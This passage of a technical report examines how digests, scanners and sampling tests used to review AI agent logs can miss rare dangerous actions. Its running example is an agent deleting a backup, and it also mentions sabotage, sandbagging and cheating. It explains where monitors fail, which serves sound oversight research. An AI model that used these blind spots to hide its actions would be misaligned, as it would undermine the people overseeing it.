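Simple scores can also miss damage that produces no error. The server printed nothing when the agent deleted the backup, so a score based on errors would be zero. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) uses a broader set of signs that are easy to compute, including repeated commands, failed tool calls and users who rephrase their requests. Three annotators found 82% of the agent runs chosen this way informative for a developer, compared with 74% of runs chosen for their length and 54% of random ones. But "informative" included examples of good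 work, and the study didn't measure how many dangerous runs the signals missed. The server transcript might show none of the warning signs, and could even have counted as a success if the user had replied with thanks.

How the scores are combined over a long run also matters. *TRACER* (2026) tries to predict when an agent's run will break down from signs of uncertainty at each step. Taking the maximum worked better than adding or multiplying, because breakdowns tended to follow a few sharp spikes in uncertainty, which the other methods diluted. A transcript with three dangerous commands among 400 ordinary messages is similar, so its harm estimate should probably come from its worst step.

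### Scanning first and selecting second

A better way to use an imperfect scanner is to run the selection rule only on the sentences it flags. At a 5% false-positive rate, the scanner flags about 500 harmless sentences in the example log, of which 250 are test results and about 13 come from each of the nineteen smaller groups.

The program now measures each sentence's reward against the flagged sentences only. If the scanner flagged g of the deletions, Lin and Bilmes's diversity term keeps choosing from a routine group of n flagged sentences, m of them already in the digest, as long as

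√(m+1) − √m > √(g/n)

When the scanner flags all three deletions, the program first picks 21 test results and one sentence from each smaller group, 40 sentences in total, so the first deletion appears at pick 41. If the scanner flags only two, the program first picks 31 test results and two sentences from each smaller group, so the first deletion appears at pick 70, outside the budget.

Suppose the scanner catches each deletion 80% of the time, roughly the best model auditors' recall for sandbagging, and its misses are independent. The chance that it flags all three deletions is then 0.8³, or 51%.

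| Deletions flagged | Chance | Pick at which the first appears | In a 50-sentence digest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | About 41 | Yes |
| 2 | 38% | About 70 | No |
| 1 | 10% | About 121 | No |
| 0 | 1% | Never | No |

The scanner finds at least one deletion 99% of the time, but the digest shows one only 51% of the time. Almost all of the loss comes from the selection step, which still favours large groups.

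A team could fix this by giving each flagged group the same number of places in the digest. A deletion would then appear by pick 21 whenever the scanner had flagged at least one, so the chance of the digest including a deletion would rise to 99%. Halving the false-positive rate to 2.5% would also help. If the scanner flagged two deletions, one would then enter the digest at about pick 36, and the overall chance would be 90%.

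Treating the scanner's misses as independent favours the repaired version. The three commands are nearly identical, so a scanner that misses one will often miss them all. If it always flagged all three or none, the summary would include a deletion 80% of the time under either selection rule.

False alarms are also unlikely to spread evenly across the log. A scanner for destructive commands would mostly flag harmless deletions, which most resemble the dangerous ones. A program that clusters the flagged lines could put both kinds in the same group and show a harmless one. It should therefore show the line with the highest harm estimate in each group instead of the most typical one.

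### Dangers that nobody listed

The main objection to harm weights and scanners is that they find only what their designers thought of. Zhang's judges check for overselling and monitor evasion, and a deleted backup doesn't clearly count as either. Sumers and colleagues point out that developers usually train classifiers on a specific set of harms. People can't easily check the traffic that classifiers don't flag, because there is too much of it and reading it raises privacy concerns. If scanners decide everything that reaches the digest, the reviewer loses the chance to notice something new. Selecting for diversity is attractive because it doesn't require a list of harms.

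A scanner can be open-ended, and the digest can reserve some places for outliers. Dubois and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, such as whether anything went wrong, and adding an "other" category in which the model explains what it found. In Anthropic's monitoring, the model that flagged purchases of materials for explosives had instructions of this kind.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test than a single example. Models read agent transcripts without a fixed list of problems, propose categories, and refine them until new transcripts add nothing. On six collections of transcripts, the resulting lists included between 73% and 91% of the types of failure that people had identified, as well as others that people had missed. Open-ended reading can therefore find unlisted problems, but it also misses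 some that people already know about. These percentages are for types of failure, not individual cases, and a type that occurs once in 10,000 runs may be much harder to find than one that human annotators noticed.

Open-ended instructions also don't help with transcripts that the model never reads. *Insights Generator* (2026) tells its exploring agents not to limit themselves to a known list of failures, but suggests samples of 50 to 200 runs. If three runs in 10,000 are dangerous, a random sample of 200 includes at least one of them about 6% of the time. The system also has a useful method for finding steps that an agent failed to take, such as checking that a backup exists. The explorer predicts what text the log would contain if the agent had taken the step, searches for that text, and compares runs with and without it.

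In the example log, reserving places for outliers can keep a dangerous deletion in the summary when the scanner misses it. Suppose the scanner has no rule that covers backups, so it flags each deletion only by accident, 5% of the time. It would then have a 14% chance of flagging at least one. In a clean log, ten outlier places chosen by distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour would certainly include a deletion. With 200 garbled lines in the log, they would include a deletion only 14% of the time. If the dangerous deletions also had a similarity of 0.7 to a group of harmless deletions, the garbled lines would rank ahead of them and fill all ten places.

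The reply therefore holds for unfamiliar dangers that look unusual, provided there isn't much junk. Catching unfamiliar dangers that look routine depends on the open-ended scanner reading the whole transcript and detecting the conflict with the user's request. If the scanner misses the conflict, selecting for diversity won't catch it. Scanners do have blind spots, but similarity measures share many of them, which weakens the objection somewhat.

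### One way to divide fifty places

A reviewer who has time to read 50 log sentences could divide them like this. Nobody appears to have tested this division, and the exact numbers are a matter of judgement.

| Places | How the program fills them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | One sentence from each group flagged for a known harm, highest harm estimate first | Dangers that someone could describe in advance |
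| 10 | Sentences that an open-ended scanner put in "other", with no two alike | Unlisted dangers that a model can recognise in context |
| 10 | Lines farthest from their tenth-nearest neighbour, after removing obvious junk | Unlisted dangers that look unusual |
| 5 | One line from each of the five largest groups, with a count | Normal activity and harmful repetition |
| 5 | Random lines from the whole log | Common problems that every other part missed |

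The known harms get the most places because scanning is the only change here that can use the user's instructions to tell a dangerous deletion from a harmless one. With a 5% false-positive rate, the flagged sentences in the example log fall into 21 groups, one more than the places available. If the scanner flags at least one deletion, the digest omits the deletions only if their group has the lowest harm estimate of the 21.

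The five counted lines would represent 6,052 of the 10,000 sentences, so the reader would get a fair idea of what the agent mostly did. The random lines have almost no chance of catching the deletions, but they can reveal larger omissions. If a fifth of the log consisted of something that none of the other rules showed, at least one of five random lines would show it about two times in three.

Unused places in one part of the digest should go to another. If the scanner for known harms flags only four groups, its other 16 places could go to outliers, where extra places are most useful because junk fills many of them. Moving places to the scanner is riskier. If it took all 50 on a day with hundreds of alarms, the digest would lose the only parts that don't depend on a model recognising the danger.

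## How can reviewers measure what a summary has dropped?

Reviewers can estimate what a digest leaves out by reading a sample of the discarded text, planting known cases, comparing two searches, or checking a scanner against human labels. Any of these can expose a bad method, but when dangerous items are as rare as the three backup deletions, proving that nothing is missing would take a lot of work with any of them.

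### Reading a sample of the discarded text

Lawyers who search large document collections call this an elusion test. Elusion is the share of the discarded text that should have been kept:

elusion = dangerous sentences discarded / all sentences discarded

Suppose a digest shows 50 sentences from the example log. A reviewer reads 300 of the other 9,950 at random and finds nothing dangerous. Elusion could still be well above zero. If 1% of the discarded sentences were dangerous, 300 random ones would include none about 5% of the time, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The shortcut for a sample of n sentences with no dangerous ones is known as the rule of three:

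upper limit ≈ 3 / n

Here that is 3/300, or 1%, so up to about 100 dangerous sentences could remain in the discard.

If the discard contains all three backup deletions, a sample of 300 has only a 9% chance of including one. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer must read a fraction f of the discard such that

1 − (1 − f)³ = 0.95

which gives an f of about 63%, or 6,280 sentences. At 15 words a sentence, that takes more than six hours, compared with ten for the entire log.

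Even these times hold only if the reviewer can recognise a dangerous sentence on its own. If the reviewer must also read five messages on either side of each sentence, 300 sentences take about 22 hours instead of 18 minutes.

Low elusion is also easy to mistake for high recall. A digest that omits all three deletions has an elusion of 3/9,950, or 0.03%, but its recall is zero.

Sampling a suspect category more heavily can also help here. A reviewer could read all 266 delete commands from the earlier example in about 16 minutes.

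### What lawyers have learned about proving recall

Companies in lawsuits often have to search collections too large to read and hand over every document relevant to a request. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and lawyers read from the top until relevant ones become scarce. The other side then wants evidence that the lawyers found nearly all the relevant documents.

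Searchers can badly overestimate how much they have found. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but had found only 20%. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent example from an Irish lawsuit over an insurance company's failure. Barristers used two competing tools to search 169,000 documents for material on ten topics.

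For one of the tools, O'Halloran and colleagues compared the elusion test that its provider recommended with a blind check, in which an independent reviewer judged a mixture of accepted, rejected and unread documents without knowing which were which. Across the six topics that had both results, the elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points on five and understated it by 14 points on the other. In the worst case, the elusion test estimated recall at 91% and the blind check estimated it at 55%.

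The result also depended on who read the sample. On another topic, the estimated recall was 89% when the original reviewers read the sample and 15% when an independent reviewer read the same one. Two of the study's researchers had developed the rival tool, so they had an interest in the outcome.

One reason for the gap is that this kind of elusion test samples only documents that nobody has read. It assumes that the reviewers correctly judged everything they did read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* works through an invented case with five million documents:

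| | Accepted by reviewers | Rejected by reviewers | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

A test that samples only the unread documents estimates recall at 250,000/330,000, or 76%. When the calculation includes the reviewers' mistakes, recall is 225,000/605,000, or 37%. The same problem can occur with digests. If a reviewer sees `rm -rf /srv/backup/db` in the digest and takes it for routine clean-up, sampling the discarded sentences won't reveal the mistake.

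ACEDS also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. An elusion test in the study estimated recall at 100%, but a blind sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the study involved 45,004 documents and a team of 24 reviewers. A generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents in the same collection.

Some courts now require the broader check. The model is an order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). It requires a blind review of 3,000 documents, with the same three sample sizes as in the table, and defines recall as

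recall = found / (found + wrongly rejected + never read)

where each term is an estimated number of relevant documents. The order considers a recall of 70% to 80% consistent with an adequate review, but it does not treat the figure as decisive. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents contain anything new and important or mostly repeat what they already have.

That second question is useful to safety reviewers, because one new kind of sabotage matters more than a hundred repeats of a known shortcut. The 70% to 80% standard fits their work less well, because several documents in a lawsuit may record the same fact, while a dangerous act may appear in only one transcript.

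#### Sample size, several stages and repeated tests

Many lawyers rely on standard sample sizes. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. In the example log, that margin is about 200 discarded sentences. A sample of 2,399 would include at least one of the three deletions only 56% of the time.

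Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, explain that a sample of 385 or 2,400 documents gives only a coarse estimate of recall. It may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. The estimate's precision depends on how many relevant documents are in the sample, and when relevant documents are rare, even a large sample contains few.

Grossman and Cormack also point out that losses multiply when a review has several stages. If keywords find 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those and human reviewers recognise 75% of what remains, overall recall is

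0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%

A log review has similar stages. If a scanner flags 80% of the dangerous cases, the digest shows 60% of those, and the reader recognises 90% of the ones shown, overall recall is about 43%. A team that reported only the scanner's 80% would greatly overstate how many dangerous cases the review catches.

Testing repeatedly until the result is good enough creates another error. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show this with a collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is to find half of them. A team labels n random documents in advance and stops once it has come across half of those. For a large collection, its average recall is

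0.5 × n / (n + 1)

which is about 45% when n is 10. The team stops at the first moment the sample looks good, and that moment tends to come slightly too early. Lewis and colleagues correct for this with stopping rules that sometimes require the team to find more of the labelled documents.

A developer who adjusts a summarizer after every failed elusion test can eventually pass by chance. Suppose 1% of the discard is dangerous and none of the adjustments help. Each new sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing nothing dangerous, so ten attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean result. The developer should use one sample for adjustments and a new one for the final test.

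The people who judge the final sample should also be independent of the process being tested. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) consider this independence necessary for any valid estimate of recall. For AI logs, this means the model that scanned the transcripts should not also label the test sample.

### Planting known cases

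A team can also add dangerous cases to a log, run the full process, and count how many reach the digest, much as Mehta did with invented email addresses. This measures recall directly because the team knows how many there were. If all n planted cases survive, the lower limit on recall at 95% confidence is

0.05^(1/n)

If summaries keep all 20 of 20 test cases, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on recall is about 86%. If they keep only 18, the limit falls to about 72%. Showing recall of at least 95% at the same confidence level takes 59 cases with none dropped, and showing at least 99% takes 299.

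The limit applies only to cases like those in the test, so the variety of the cases matters as much as their number. Twenty deletions with an obvious word such as "backup" in the path provide little evidence about an agent that misreports its work. They may not count as 20 separate tests either, because a fixed selection rule will probably treat near-identical cases the same way.

The planted cases can also change the result. If a team adds 20 similar backup deletions to the example log, they form a group of 23 with the original three. With its default settings, HDBSCAN would give the deletions their own cluster instead of labelling them as noise. The method would then pass the test even though it fails on the real log. A safer test uses 20 copies of the log, with one small case planted in each.

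Realistic test cases are hard to write. A tester's invented sabotage may be more obvious than real sabotage, or use wording that doesn't match the rest of the transcript. Real incidents are a better source, but a team has few of them and may already have used them to design the scanner.

### Comparing two searches

Two independent searches of the same logs can give an estimate of how many cases both missed. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ cases, and m cases appear in both sets, the estimated total is

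total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one search finds 12 dangerous cases, a second finds 10, and six of these cases appear in both. The second search found half of the first search's 12 cases, which suggests that it finds about half of all cases. If its 10 cases are half of the total, the total is 20. Together the searches found 16 different cases, so about four have not been found.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It would be 24 if the searches had shared five cases and about 17 if they had shared seven.

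The formula assumes that a case found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This assumption fails when both searches tend to miss the same kinds of case. Suppose there are really 40 cases, and in 20 of them the agent explains in writing what it is doing. If both searches can recognise only those 20, they could easily produce the same counts of 12, 10 and six. The estimate would still be 20, because neither search could find the other 20 cases.

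Two language models that review the same transcript are likely to miss the same things. They may have been trained on similar text, and neither has access to reasoning that the agent didn't write down. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes three model reviewers that all receive the same instructions and examples. Using three reviewers may reduce random errors, but their agreement is weak evidence that they found everything.

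A better pair of searches would use different evidence. One could cover the transcripts while the other compared the server's files before and after each run. The second would detect a missing backup even if the agent never mentioned it. METR's check against the agents' message board worked because the board was a separate record. Searches for different kinds of danger cause the opposite problem, because they find few of the same cases, which makes the estimate too high.

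With more than two searches, a team can use an estimator developed by the statistician Anne Chao. If f₁ is the number of cases that only one search found and f₂ the number that exactly two found, the estimated number still missing is

missing ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

If five scanners find 30 cases, 12 of them found by only one scanner and six by exactly two, the formula gives an estimate of 144/12, or 12, further cases that all five missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses such estimates to decide when a review can stop, and reports good results in simulations. The formula allows for some cases being harder to find than others, but it can't count cases that none of the scanners can recognise.

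A second search can be useful without any formula. On one topic in the Irish lawsuit, the rival tool found five times as many relevant documents as the provider's tool. If the reviewers' labels were right, the provider's tool had found at most a fifth of the relevant documents, although its recall had been estimated at 51% from an elusion test.

### Checking what a scanner did not flag

A team can check a scanner by comparing its results with human labels. The guide by Dubois and colleagues, which AISI wrote with CAISI, METR and others, recommends stratified sampling, which means sampling separately from each kind of result. The sample should cover every category the scanner uses, as well as borderline and low-confidence cases. If the scanner reports only positive results, people should also read some of the transcripts it didn't flag, because any cases it missed will be among them.

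Suppose a scanner flags 500 of 10,000 transcripts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 500 | 9,500 |
| Read by people | 100 | 400 |
| Dangerous in the sample | 10 | 1 |
| Estimated dangerous in total | 50 | about 24 |

The scanner caught an estimated 68% of the dangerous transcripts. People read a fifth of the flagged transcripts and only about one in 24 of the others, so the 10 dangerous transcripts they found among the flagged ones represent about 50, and the one they found among the others represents about 24. The estimated recall is therefore 50/(50 + 24). The raw sample figure, 10 of 11 or 91%, is too high because it ignores this difference in sampling rates.

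This estimate depends heavily on one transcript. With one dangerous case among 400, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 130. Recall could therefore be anywhere between 28% and 98%, even if the figure of 50 is right. Reading more flagged transcripts would hardly narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged ones.

To find more examples of a rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues suggest running the scanner on a larger dataset, or using a broader scanner first and having people label what it flags. To find agents that cheat by searching the internet, the broad scanner could flag all internet use. They also suggest adding synthetic cases when some categories are rare or missing, which is a form of planting. But a broad scanner can miss cases too, so people still need to read some of the transcripts it did not flag.

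The human raters should not see the scanner's answers or know what result the researchers expect. Subjective labels such as harmfulness need several raters, because people often disagree about them. The team has to repeat the validation when it changes the scanner's underlying model, since models can respond differently to the same instructions.

In the guide's example, a scanner for refusals labelled 99% of about 400 samples correctly across four categories. This is impressive, but refusals were common enough to study and fairly easy to judge, and the scanner was checked against one researcher's labels. The guide lists the right size for a validation set as an open question.

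### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

A team can forecast how much dangerous behaviour a large log should contain and compare that with what its digests show. To make such a forecast, Jones and colleagues start with a few hundred or thousand prompts and estimate the probability that the model's answer to each one shows the dangerous behaviour. A prompt that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts would look safe in an ordinary test, but its estimated probability still provides information about the risk.

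The method takes the ten prompts with the highest probabilities of producing the behaviour and fits a line that predicts how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. As a simplified example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The size of the exponent fell by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of prompts grew tenfold. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

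Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for such requests, 34% of forecasts of the worst prompt were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts and that the ten highest results represent the extreme cases. Users may change their requests after a refusal or use the model for something new. The experiments covered increases of at most a thousandfold, but a popular model may receive billions of requests.

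Estimating each probability can take thousands of answers to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If P(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x and Q(x) is the altered model's, the estimate from k answers is

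p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that the altered model gives 10,000 times as often as the original counts for only 1/10,000. This matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Their results also show why testing each prompt once isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it used its most likely response. After 10,000 attempts at each request, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

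Suppose a forecast predicts 30 dangerous answers in a month of logs, but the digests show none. Even if the forecast is ten times too high and the true expected number is three, a month with no dangerous answers would happen only about 5% of the time. The team would have good reason to suspect that its digests are dropping dangerous answers, but the forecast can't show where those answers are. These experiments also used short answers and multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about acts such as deleting a backup halfway through a long agent run.

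### What a digest should state

The simplest way to prevent summaries from dropping material unnoticed is to attach a statement of omissions to each one. The order in the Broiler Chicken case offers a useful example, requiring each side to disclose any additional rules it used to exclude documents, any files it couldn't open or process, and a table showing how the expert judged every document in the test sample.

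The table below gives a possible statement for the example log. It uses the digest that Lin and Bilmes's diversity term produces with a similarity-based reward and one cluster per group. The test results and unreadable transcripts are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Source | 10,000 log sentences; two further transcripts were unreadable |
| Sentences shown and dropped | 50 shown, 9,950 dropped |
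| Clusters | One of 5,000 (28 shown), nineteen of 263 (22 shown in total), one of 3 (none shown) |
| Unclustered sentences | None |
| Scanners | None used |
| Sample of dropped text | An independent reviewer read 300 random sentences and found none dangerous; up to about 100 could remain |
| Planted cases | 20 varied cases of three sentences, each in its own copy of the log; none reached the digest, so recall for such cases is probably below 14% |

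The planted cases show that this method loses small groups, although the clean sample looks reassuring on its own. The most useful entry is "one of 3 (none shown)", because a reviewer can open and read those three sentences in seconds.

A large log may have thousands of clusters, so the statement should first list the clusters that have no sentence in the digest, starting with the smallest. If a scanner flagged more items than the digest could show, the statement should also include the number left out and a link to them.

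Cluster sizes help only if the dangerous sentences have their own cluster. If the program groups them with sentences about harmless deletions, the statement needs a breakdown by folder, just as a merged line with a count does.
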